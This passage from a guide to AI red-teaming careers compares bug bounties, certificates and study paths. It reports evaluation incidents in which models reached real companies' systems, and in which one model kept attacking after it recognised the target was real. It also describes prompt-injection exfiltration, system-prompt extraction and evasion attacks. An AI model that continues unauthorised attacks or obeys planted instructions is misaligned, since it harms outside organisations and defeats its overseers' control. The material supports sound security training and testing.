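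The protection doesn't widen a programme's scope, and it covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional software, in every new programme, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI version. A beginner who sees a safe-harbour badge should check which of the two it refers to.

### When a stranger's agent reads the test page

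**Example – A planted page finds the wrong visitor**

A tester joins a company's bug bounty for its browsing agent. They publish a page on their own website that instructs agents to send the user's address book to the tester's server, and they plan to open the page from a test account. Before they do, a stranger's agent finds the page during a search and follows the instruction.

The tester owned the website and had the developer's permission to test the agent, but nobody had asked the stranger whose address book left their account, and the developer could not consent for them. A safe harbour like HackerOne's would not cover the address book either if a separate mail provider stored it. Similarly, OpenAI's bounty rules (2026) say that people who test risks from MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third parties.

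The tester also needed the stranger's permission, and had no way to get it. The tester might reply that anyone can publish text on their own website, and that the stranger chose to send an agent there. That would be a good defence for an article that quotes a prompt injection to explain it, but it is a poor one for a page designed to take data from its visitors, with a server ready to receive it. Whether the test was legal is less certain, and probably depends on the country, the tester's intentions and what the agent did.

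The closest parallel is one of the 2026 incidents described below, in which a model under evaluation put a malicious package in a public software registry and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the model did not reach those systems and had no information about them; they fetched the package during their ordinary work. The comparison is imperfect because a package contains code and the registry belonged to someone else, but in both cases the publisher had no control over who would retrieve the item.

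The tester could have avoided the problem by putting the page on a private network or behind a login that only the test account had. Asking search engines not to list a page is weaker protection, since a crawler can ignore the request. If the agent can open only public pages, the tester should plant a harmless instruction, such as one to add an agreed word to a summary. An unexpected visit should trigger the stop rule. The tester should then take down the page, avoid opening any data that arrived, and tell the bounty programme.

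Irarrázaval's public challenge avoided this difficulty because he owned the mailbox and had invited people to try to make his assistant leak from it.

### How models under test reached real companies

The package came from one of three incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own evaluations and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

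The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges with Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for AI developers. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the secret string.

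In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, which stayed online for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that installs packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company. Earlier in the run, it had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

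The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). The open connection and the false statement in the prompt support that view. But Opus 4.7 continued, which is evidence against it, and Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 didn't behave ideally either. Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, and a tester can't rely on a model to detect that the isolation has failed.

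Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by 7 August, Meta and OpenAI had also blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular for their models' attacks on outside organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the company whose name matched a fictional one. Irregular normally checks that fictional names don't belong to real businesses, but its staff missed this one because the website was not widely known. Irregular says nobody noticed sooner because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and because ordinary security alarms are little help when the model is supposed to be attacking something.

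The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports strong objections to this account. Irregular had described the disclosures as one underlying issue, not separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that several intrusions with a shared cause are still several intrusions. He also noted that Irregular mentioned human oversight, an obscure website and newly registered names without saying which had caused the problem. Checking names again before each test would help only if the real website had appeared after Irregular designed the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute was more open about unsanctioned activity in its own tests that summer. It named the models, counted the incidents and published when it detected them.

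### What a tester should do about isolation

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The tester has to prevent outside connections before the test begins:

- Block all outside connections by default, and allow only those that the test needs. Before the first run and after every change, try to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.
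- Give fictional companies web addresses that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test for this purpose.
- Tell the agent which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks this would probably have kept its models off the internet. But a model can ignore its prompt, so the network still needs a block.
- Agree in writing whether the client or the testing company is responsible for isolation, and have the other one check it.
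- Stop the run automatically if anything connects to an unlisted address. This is easier than looking for suspicious behaviour, because attacks are normal in such a test and outside connections are not.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That may be true for evaluations of whether a model could run a whole cyber campaign, but a beginner testing an email assistant doesn't need that access.

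If a test reaches an outsider's systems, the tester should stop it, preserve the logs and notify everyone affected. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the harm held most of the evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. Testers therefore have to review their own logs, because the victim may never know about the incident.

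### Five bounty programmes compared

A bug bounty gives a beginner permission to test real products without first finding a client. The programmes differ in what they accept.

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum payment, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the minimum. Anthropic sets out its rules in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Google's figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and Microsoft's come from Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*, which describes a 2025 change. The source for 0DIN is Hall and Takahashi's (2026) beginner's guide in *AI Hacking 101*.

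| Programme | What counts | What it excludes | Stated pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent; other harmful actions by agents; leaks of OpenAI's confidential information; ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks; forbidden content with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | $250–7,500 |
| Anthropic, Model Safety | Universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Jailbreaks that work only on a particular question; ordinary software flaws, which have a separate reporting route | Up to $35,000 |
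| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or steal a model | Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content; false statements by a model | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Previously unreported security vulnerabilities in Copilot products | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; a model that pretends to run code; known flaws | $250–30,000 |
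| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Repeats of known attacks | No figures in the guide |

Anthropic accepts people by application and requires a non-disclosure agreement. It also opened a separate public bounty on HackerOne in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). 0DIN passes its findings to the companies whose models have the flaws. It can't waive the companies' terms of use, so testers should read those terms before attacking a model for 0DIN.

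The maximum payments are a poor guide to what a beginner will earn. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* states that the programme received over 140 reports about generative AI in its first year, which ended in late 2024. Google fixed something in response to about one in six and paid a little over $50,000 in total, or roughly $360 per report submitted. Payments have since grown, and the total for AI products had passed $430,000 by October 2025.

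OpenAI had rewarded only six reports when the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, and the average payout over the latest three months was the $250 minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's products may already be robust, that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting reports.

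Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That total looks far more generous, but it covers all of Microsoft's bounties. The average of about $36,000 per researcher leaves out everyone who submitted a report and earned nothing.

### Why many programmes exclude plain jailbreaks

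Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, so it is hard to say who is harmed. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it can't easily decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. And a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. Microsoft likewise accepts a prompt injection only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker.

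Companies do pay for jailbreaks when they can define success narrowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its questions on biological and chemical safety. Anthropic also gives its testers a fixed set of questions. A fixed set makes results easier to compare, and a jailbreak that works on every question is more serious than one that works on a single topic. These jailbreaks could also harm the public, so they matter even though they happen in the attacker's own session. But both companies select their testers, and a beginner without relevant experience is unlikely to get in.

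The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the open programmes should accept dangerous jailbreaks too, since someone seeking help with a weapon needs to succeed only once. That is a good argument for paying for jailbreaks that produce detailed weapons information. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks that make a model use rude language, which OpenAI gives as an example of what it excludes.

The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that a planted attack must work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 5% of the time could still catch 500 people if a criminal emailed 10,000. But reports of such attacks are hard for the company to check. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even with a clear video, and could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong or the attack worked once in a hundred tries.

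OpenAI's detailed rules are more flexible than its announcement, according to the post. They allow for less reliable attacks that have a serious effect if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. Complete logs and a measured success rate are good evidence.

### Learning from accepted and rejected reports

**Example – Three reports on the same browsing agent**

A beginner gets an agent to insult the user and reports it. The company rejects the report because the insult affected only the person who asked for it. The beginner then creates two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and plants an instruction on a private page. When the victim's account asks for a summary of the page, the agent sends an invented document to the attacker's account in 34 of 50 attempts. The company accepts this report. A month later the beginner submits the same attack reworded,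 and the company rejects it as a duplicate.

Each rejection points to something the beginner has to learn. After the first, they need to look for harm to another person, and after the last, for a different cause instead of another wording. But companies publish few of their rejections, so newcomers learn mostly from their own mistakes and other people's successes.

Hall and Takahashi recommend studying published reports to learn which boundary the attack crossed, what technique it used and why the model complied, then asking whether the idea might work elsewhere. Copying a known prompt usually produces a duplicate report. For prompt injection, they suggest listing the content an attacker can control and the tools the agent can use after reading it. They consider the explanation of why an attack works the most important part of a report. A beginner can't always be sure of the cause and should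 say so when the evidence only suggests one.

They also recommend using 0DIN's automatic scorer to check how much harmful detail a jailbreak produced, and revising the prompt if the score falls just short. The scorer gives quick feedback, but it can be wrong like any automatic judge, so a person should check a high score before reporting it.

Beginners who want to show their work to employers should also compare the rules on publication. Google asks for time to fix a flaw but otherwise lets researchers publish what they find. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say they took part, but they need permission to describe what they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

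## Courses, certificates and the training pipeline

A tester whose best findings are confidential can still show an employer a certificate. Training companies launched at least four AI security certificates in the first half of 2026, with exams lasting from an hour to a week.

### What a certificate can prove

An employer who relies on a certificate assumes that the exam resembles the work, that nobody passes without skill, and that holders do the job better than similar people without the certificate. Each assumption needs its own evidence:

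- A job analysis records what people in the job do and how much each task matters, so that the exam can cover the right tasks.
- Pass rates, together with an account of how the examiner set the pass mark, give some idea of the difficulty. A low pass rate can also mean that many candidates were unprepared.
- An outcome study compares holders with people who had similar experience but did not take the exam.

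The course and exam pages for the certificates described below include no pass rates, job analyses or outcome studies. GIAC, the certification body linked to the training company SANS, comes closest to providing such evidence. It promises "job task alignment" for its AI certificates and says that a psychometrician, a test-design specialist, evaluates every exam. It used a formal study to set the 70% pass mark for a related certificate in security automation.

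EC-Council, another certification company, says in *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* that it rates the difficulty of each question and sets a pass mark between 60% and 85% for each version of an exam. A harder version should have a lower pass mark, so this makes the exam fairer to candidates, but it doesn't show whether the questions resemble the job.

It may be too early for outcome studies. OffSec opened the first exam dates for its AI red-teaming certificate on 15 July 2026, so nobody could have studied a year of its holders' work by the end of 2026. When figures do appear, readers should check what backgrounds the holders had before they enrolled.

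**Example – A provider reports that 60% of holders work in AI security**

Suppose 100 people earn a certificate, and a year later 60 of them work in AI security. If 45 of those 60 already worked in the field when they enrolled, only 15 moved into it. Some of those 15 would probably have moved anyway, because people who pay for an advanced course tend to be experienced and ambitious.

Testimonials are even weaker evidence. In an OffSec customer story, a manager calls the company's course "one of the best investments you can do for your team". He may well be right, but OffSec chose the story, and he joined while the company was still developing the course.

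### OffSec's AI-300

OffSec, which also runs the OSCP, launched its AI red-teaming course, AI-300, on 31 March 2026. OffSec's *AI-300* page lists a starting price of $1,749 and 50–100 hours of content. OffSec designed this advanced course for experienced practitioners, but formally asks only for solid security fundamentals and basic familiarity with AI systems.

The OffSec syllabus has 11 modules. Learners begin with how AI changes the places where an attacker can get in, then learn to find the AI systems in a target network. Later modules cover attacks on:

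- single agents, through their prompts, memory and tools
- groups of agents that trust one another's messages
- retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's context
- embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text in such a search
- the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and other connections to tools
- the supply chain, including training data and model weights
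- cloud platforms and model servers.

A module on threat modelling and a final simulated engagement complete the course. Prompt injection is covered mainly under single agents and has no module of its own. It also matters in several other modules, since a poisoned document in a RAG system can carry an indirect injection. This range suits someone who wants to test email assistants, because many of the flaws are in the software around the model. The syllabus has no module on measuring success rates or checking an automatic judge, so a learner needs to study those elsewhere.

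The exam is a simulated attack on a company network. Candidates have 24 hours to break in, with a supervisor watching remotely, and another 24 to submit a report. According to OffSec, the network has ten machines. Six form two chains of three, and both chains lead to the domain controller, which manages the network's accounts. A candidate who gets into either chain can also reach a separate machine with an AI flaw. The other two machines have no deliberate flaws and are included for realism.

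OffSec awards 15 points for each AI target, 10 for each conventional one and 5 for the domain controller. The total is 100, and 75 is a pass. Those figures work only if there are five AI targets, worth 75 points, and two conventional ones, worth 20. A candidate therefore needs points from at least four AI targets, because three would give at most 70. Completing only one chain can't be enough either. An OSCP holder who knows nothing about AI would fail. However, the five AI targets could involve anything from a manipulated agent to a badly configured model server, so the scoring doesn't show how much depends on prompt injection.

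OffSec encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. The policy is realistic, given how much of the work software can now do. But a pass measures the candidate together with their AI tools, and better tools could make the same exam easier next year.

The exam's reporting rules suit conventional security flaws better than prompt injection. They require steps that a competent reader can copy and paste to repeat every attack. A prompt that works three times in ten will usually fail on the first paste, yet the exam guide doesn't require candidates to report how many attempts they made or how often the attack worked. Passing the exam therefore shows that someone can break into an AI system under time pressure and document the attack, but it is weaker evidence that they can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

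Candidates who pass the exam earn both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless they complete one of three kinds of continuing education. AI security changes fast, so an employer who sees OSAI without the plus sign should ask when the candidate passed.

### Seven courses compared

Most figures in the table come from the providers, but some prices and study times come from other training companies. ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+* gives the exam price for SecAI+. QuickStart's *EC-Council Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* gives course prices for COASP, and Phoenix TS's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* gives its length. The study time and course price for Hack The Box come from *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* by ch3ngo, an independent learner.

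| Course and certificate | Level | Study time | Exam | Cost | Share on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec AI-300, OSAI+ | Advanced | 50–100 hours | 24-hour practical, then a report | From $1,749 | No separate module |
| Hack The Box AI Red Teamer path, COAE | Hard | About 116 hours for ten of the 12 modules | Seven-day practical with a report | $68 for the path; the exam comes with an annual subscription | 12 of 230 sections, or 5% |
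| INE eAIS | Help-desk staff, junior analysts, career changers | Not given | Five subject areas | Not given | One of nine listed topics, shared with jailbreaks |
| EC-Council COASP | Two years in security, or the official course | 40 hours | Six hours; 65 multiple-choice and five practical questions | $2,199 on demand; $3,299 live online | 10% of the exam |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Three to four years in IT recommended, including at least two in security | 30–60 hours | One hour; up to 60 questions, some practical | $359 for the exam | No separate share |
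| SANS SEC536, GIAC GAIPT | Penetration testers | Three sections with 15 labs | GIAC exam | $999 per attempt for GIAC's other AI certificates; the course is extra | Part of one section |
| Microsoft trainers' course for Black Hat | Beginner, but with intermediate Python | Not given | None listed | $799 | Two of six topics cover attacks through prompts |

The last column understates how much a learner can use. At Hack The Box, for example, neighbouring modules cover applications that trust a model's output and attacks that abuse MCP. Together with the prompt injection module, they make up 40 of the 230 sections, or 17%. But three modules on evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, take up 63 sections, so someone who wants to test chatbots and agents will spend more of the path on fooling classifiers than on those subjects.

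### Hack The Box and the mathematics

A reviewer called ch3ngo, who completed the Hack The Box path, gave five stars to the modules on prompt injection, model output and AI applications, three to the one on gradient-based evasion and two to the one on changing as few features of an input as possible. ch3ngo found the mathematics in the last two exhausting and relied on a language model for help, but said the ratings reflect personal experience more than the quality of the material.

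The COAE is the certificate for the same path. Elliot Belt, a penetration tester who passed it, had similar trouble. Belt, in *Retex*, writes that his habits of tracing trust boundaries and chaining small flaws carried over well, and so did his experience of writing reports. The mathematics did not. He now thinks of an evasion attack as training in reverse. Training changes a model's weights to make its error smaller, while the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to make the error larger. In the simplest version, the new input is

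*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here *x* is the original input, such as the pixels of an image, and *L* is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows which way to move each pixel to increase that error, and *ε* is the size of the step. Belt advises learners to work through such formulas with pen and paper, then program an attack without copying the course's solution. ch3ngo says learners more interested in red-teaming than model development can skip the math in the introductory module.

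They are probably thinking of different goals. Hack The Box includes evasion and data poisoning in the COAE exam, so candidates need some of the mathematics, but someone who tests email assistants mostly doesn't. That person could take the introduction to AI red-teaming and the three modules that ch3ngo liked. Together, the four modules take about 28 hours and require 350 cubes, which are Hack The Box's credits. At the prices ch3ngo quotes, one month of a $38 subscription provides 500 cubes.

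Both accounts come from people who finished, as does the enthusiastic review by 0xhackerfren in *Hack The Box Academy*. Most people who start may not finish. Hack The Box claims that thousands have studied the path, but its badge page showed only 430 completions around the start of 2026. Some people may have been waiting for the full path, since the company added modules over time. The page's 0.02% figure is a share of all the site's users, so it doesn't measure how many learners gave up.

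### Certificates with written exams

EC-Council promotes its COASP credential as hands-on and "the only credential built for offensive AI security work". OffSec and Hack The Box also sell credentials for this work, and theirs are entirely practical, whereas 65 of the 70 questions on the COASP exam are multiple-choice. The COASP exam was still at the trial stage when EC-Council published those claims.

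EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint* gives supply-chain attacks the largest share of the exam, at 15%, and prompt injection and related attacks 10%. Two of the six topics in that 10% are attack techniques, and the others include documenting an attack, US Defense Department data policy and the effect on an organisation's mission. COASP therefore suits someone who writes assessments for military clients better than it suits someone who mainly wants to practise attacks. One of the course's ten modules covers prompt injection and other attacks on language-model applications. The course also includes reconnaissance and automated vulnerability scanning, according to EC-Council's *COASP Brochure* (2026).

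CompTIA's *SecAI+* exam is for people who protect AI systems or use AI in security work. Securing AI systems accounts for 40% of the exam and AI-assisted security for 24%, with the rest covering basic concepts, governance and compliance. One candidate wrote on CompTIA's forum, in *Recommendation/Advice/Experience on SecAI+*, that OWASP featured more than expected and that the exam began with three practical questions. Candidates have about a minute per question, which is enough to test their knowledge of vocabulary and standard defences but too short for an attack that takes 89 attempts.

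INE's eAIS is the only certificate here for people new to security. INE launched it in June to fill the gap between general AI knowledge and advanced red-teaming (INE, 2026). Learners study injection, leaks and excessive permissions, then apply safeguards and test whether they work. A help-desk worker could learn the basics from it, but it would not show that they are ready to lead an assessment for a client.

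The SANS equivalent, *SEC536*, is closer to penetration testing. Its first section covers direct and indirect injection, poisoned memory and RAG. GIAC offers the matching exam, for the *Offensive AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT)* certificate. It says independent study or work experience may be enough preparation, so an experienced tester could save the cost of the course. GIAC charges $899 for a retake and $499 for renewal of its other AI certificates. It says holders can renew by earning 36 education credits or taking the exam again. Belt warns that SANS uses "offensive AI" for some courses about attacking with AI rather than attacking AI systems.

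### Learning from Microsoft's red team

Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team have taught at Black Hat, a security conference, for several years. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* describes a class on conventional software flaws, flaws specific to AI, and harmful model behaviour. It covers real vulnerabilities in Microsoft products and how the company fixed them, which outsiders could hardly learn any other way. In 2025 Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez taught a two-day class called *Breaking GenAI*, according to Black Hat's *BHUS25 Training Map*.

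Minnich, who co-wrote the team's paper on 100 products, and Lopez, who created PyRIT, also teach the recorded course in the table, Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*. It covers prompt attacks, conversations over several turns, agents, content harms and tools such as garak and PyRIT. Students also write Python to simulate attacks and analyse the responses. The course covers less than AI-300 but spends more of its time on attacking models directly, and its teachers have done this work for a large employer. For comparison, *AI SecureOps*, a live two-day class at DEF CON in August 2026, cost $2,000.

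Employers rarely require a certificate, so a course is easier to justify for what it teaches than for the certificate, unless a particular employer or client asks for one.

### Who pays to train people, and what they get

Companies and governments also pay people to learn, usually through competitions, and often receive attack data in return.

Amazon's contest for universities, described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), is among the most elaborate. Amazon funded ten teams from academic research laboratories. Five built programs that attacked AI coding assistants, and the other five built assistants that had to resist the attacks and remain useful. The defenders all started with a model that Amazon had trained for the contest. The attackers could reach that model only through the defenders' assistants, without access to its weights.

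In each tournament, every attacking program held 200 conversations with every assistant, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation allowed up to five prompts. After complaints that attackers had no chance to study their opponents, Amazon added 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each later tournament. The programs could adapt by themselves between the unscored and scored conversations, but the students could not adjust them by hand.

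An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Software checked the code for flaws, and if it found none, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority vote. To save time, the experts judged the request more than the reply, so if an assistant answered a malicious request with any code, even harmless code, the attack counted as a success. This rule could make the assistants look more dangerous than they were.

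Amazon also reduced an attacking team's score if its successful attacks were too similar, and a defending team's score if its assistant became less useful. Students therefore had to avoid duplicate attacks and excessive refusals, both of which matter in professional testing. But they worked mostly on jailbreaks and insecure code, because the attacking program played the user and nobody planted text in an email or web page.

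The teams received funding, software tools, expert-labelled conversations and opponents. Amazon gained new attack and defence methods from the teams' published papers. It also ran the tournaments and arranged the labelling, so it presumably kept a copy of the data. Few beginners can enter such a programme, because the teams came from existing research groups.

Public competitions are open to many more people, and sponsors get attacks from them cheaply. In the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, the prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, compared with about $52 for the hired experts in *Render Before Reading*. The comparison is crude because the targets differed and the prize money excludes the organisers' costs, but it helps explain why AI developers sponsor competitions. Split equally, the prizes would have given each entrant about $86.

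Some competition organisers publish the attacks that entrants submit, and others use them in commercial products. Entrants may want to check whether the rules let them describe their own attacks afterwards, since being able to do so could be worth more to them than the prize.

Some organisers pay for people to take part, as when the 2023 DEF CON contest flew students in. Judges at the 2024 event coached participants, but that kind of coaching is harder to find than a place to practise.

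### Government frameworks for jobs and training

The US government's NICE Framework breaks cybersecurity work into tasks and lists the knowledge and skills each one requires. The Defense Department has a similar catalogue, the DoD Cyber Workforce Framework. Employers can use both to write job descriptions and choose courses, though neither includes funding for training.

Course sellers advertise that their courses match standard cybersecurity work roles. Securium Academy's *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300) The Complete 2026 Guide to AI Security Certifications* connects COASP with two general NICE roles, threat analysis and vulnerability analysis. It also lists an AI-specific military role, AI test and evaluation specialist (number 672). GIAC publishes a guide to how its certificates fit NICE and Directive 8140, the Defense Department's rules on qualifications for cyber staff.

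A match is only a claim about what a course covers. The seller can make it without testing whether graduates can perform the tasks, and it does not mean the Defense Department has given its approval. Candidates for military work should ask the hiring office which certificates it accepts for the specific role.

The government's course catalogue, run by CISA, includes a private online course in which students attack AI systems, work with instructors and finish by protecting a live chatbot or their own application. The catalogue entry links the course to NICE tasks and skills. Graduate School USA, which has long trained federal employees, offers an AI security certificate that covers direct and indirect injection and ends with a course on AI red-teaming and assurance. Both programmes teach attack and defence, which suits public employees who will be responsible for a system after the test.

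### Can beginners get supervised work?

In November 2026, OffSec announced guided Saturday sessions with mentors for people studying AI-300. The mentors can correct a learner's mistakes, but the sessions don't replace a job in which the learner tests a real client's product alongside someone accountable for the result.

Junior posts seem scarce. Tech Jack Solutions' careers page, *AI Red Teamer*, claims that 10a Labs hires people with a degree and an interest in the field for $60,000–70,000. In its own 2026 advertisements, 10a Labs offers more but also asks for experience. The page doesn't explain the difference, so a graduate can't count on finding the lower-paid post with lower entry requirements.

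Internships vary in quality. Belt, who describes himself as an intern on a purple team, had a substantial background in offensive security before he started. The all-intern red team described in Ren and colleagues' interviews had real work but apparently no experienced red-teamer to learn from.

Penetration testers have the best chance of supervised work because they can take on an AI project at their current employer, where colleagues can check the parts that are familiar to them. Microsoft's AI Red Team is another option, as it accepts people without AI experience. Someone new to both security and AI will usually need a first job in one of the two. A useful interview question is who reviews a junior tester's findings before the client sees them.

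### Will legal duties create jobs?

Tech Jack Solutions lists four policies and frameworks that supposedly drive demand for AI red-teamers. Only one is a law that companies have to follow. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, Google's Secure AI Framework is a company's guidance, and President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order in January 2025.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. This supports demand for specialists, but the requirement applies to a small group of companies, and the largest already had red teams. Companies can also meet part of the requirement with automated attacks.

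The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will affect many more companies. These systems will have to be robust and secure against attempts to manipulate them. But a 2026 EU law postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement removed a deadline that course sellers had been using to suggest urgent demand.

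Even when the duties apply, they may create fewer red-team jobs than you might expect from the number of regulated products. The Act lets the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A company could give the work to its existing security staff, buy a scanner or hire a consultant for two weeks. Requiring an independent tester to attack each product would create more work for consultants than requiring only a written assessment, which might mostly employ compliance staff.

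Tech Jack Solutions also reports about 44 job advertisements on Indeed in a category for AI security researchers. This single count is undated and comes from a secondary source, but it is small enough that a few large employers could change it noticeably. Advertisements that give a legal duty as the reason for the job would be better evidence that regulation creates demand than any count of the laws.

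## The order of study practitioners recommend

People who test AI systems for a living largely agree on what a newcomer should learn, but they recommend different orders, mostly because they are writing for different readers.

### Four published paths

In his February 2025 guide to hacking AI applications, bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker tells readers to learn how current models work, then practise steering them, and only then study attack scenarios. Steering matters because a tester may later need a model to call a particular tool, print a piece of code or lie to its user. One exercise is to put a secret in a system prompt and try to extract it. Once readers have a decent understanding, Thacker advises them to stop studying theory and use models in some small way for every task they do. Jason Haddix, who runs the security company Arcanum, gives similar advice in Simply Defensive's *From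 Blue Team Challenges to AI Innovations*, where he tells defenders to start by using AI on the tasks that annoy them.

Thacker assumes in much of his guide that readers know the basics of application security, so a working web tester can use it as it stands. He sends readers without that background to free web-hacking courses and warns that nobody becomes a web tester overnight.

TryHackMe's *How to Learn AI Red Teaming From Scratch* (September 2026) recommends learning conventional red-teaming first, then how models work, and then prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned documents. The company claims that 80% of the work is ordinary red-teaming and only 20% is new. TryHackMe sells security training, and the path it recommends uses its own lessons and ends with its own certificate, though the introductory module is free.

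TryHackMe supports the 80% figure with one case rather than a measurement. The case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A single email could make Copilot leak internal documents without the victim clicking on anything. The attack chained several weaknesses in the software around the model, which is familiar work for a red-teamer. But it began with an indirect prompt injection that had to get past a filter designed to catch such attacks, so a tester who knew only the familiar 80% could not have started it.

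Johann Rehberger already had security experience when he began studying machine learning in 2020, as he describes in *Getting the hang of machine learning* on Embrace The Red. At Microsoft he had managed a team that attacked the company's machine-learning services through their applications and networks, but not the models themselves. To learn about the models, he took several courses, built an application that decides whether a photo shows a husky, and then planned to attack it. The courses he lists are now old, but the order he followed still suits an experienced tester who wants to understand models in depth.

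In *Getting Started with AI Hacking*, Brian Fehrman, a tester at Black Hills Information Security, begins with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and leaves language models for later posts. He admits that his company may have written about PyRIT and document search too soon, before covering the fundamentals.

People who start with classifiers first learn evasion, which means changing an input so that the classifier mislabels it. For his doctorate, Fehrman altered features of malicious Office macros, such as the length of the names in the code. About 2,566 of some 3,800 files that a classifier had recognised as malicious then passed as harmless. Trainers at NVIDIA taught attacks of this kind alongside prompt injection in a two-day class in 2024. Evasion is a good starting point for someone who will test malware or fraud detectors, but people who want to test email assistants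 can learn it later.

### Security first or models first

Russel Van Tuyl, who leads more than 50 consultants at SpecterOps, makes a good case for learning security first. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), he says he mostly finds old mistakes in new systems. Companies connect a chatbot to email, customer records and cloud services, and give it far more access than it needs. He suggests asking what identity the system has, what it can read, what it can do and what happens if someone abuses that access.

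Haddix describes the same kind of mistake in an interview with Joe South, *Hackers Cracked AI Security*. A chat application streamed its logs to every user's browser, so anyone who opened the developer tools could read everybody else's conversations. But in another test, his team needed prompt injection to make a security company's agent fetch the team's data and poison the system with it. The client had not considered that threat.

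Other practitioners think security experience carries over well. Erick Galinkin, a researcher at NVIDIA who used to analyse malware, tells South in *Inside Offensive AI* that security skills apply to AI more widely than people expect. He recommends treating a language model as an untrusted user. Daniel Fabian, who directs red-teaming at Google, considers an attacker's mindset the most critical asset. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate. Google can pair its AI specialists with a conventional red team, so one person doesn't need every skill.

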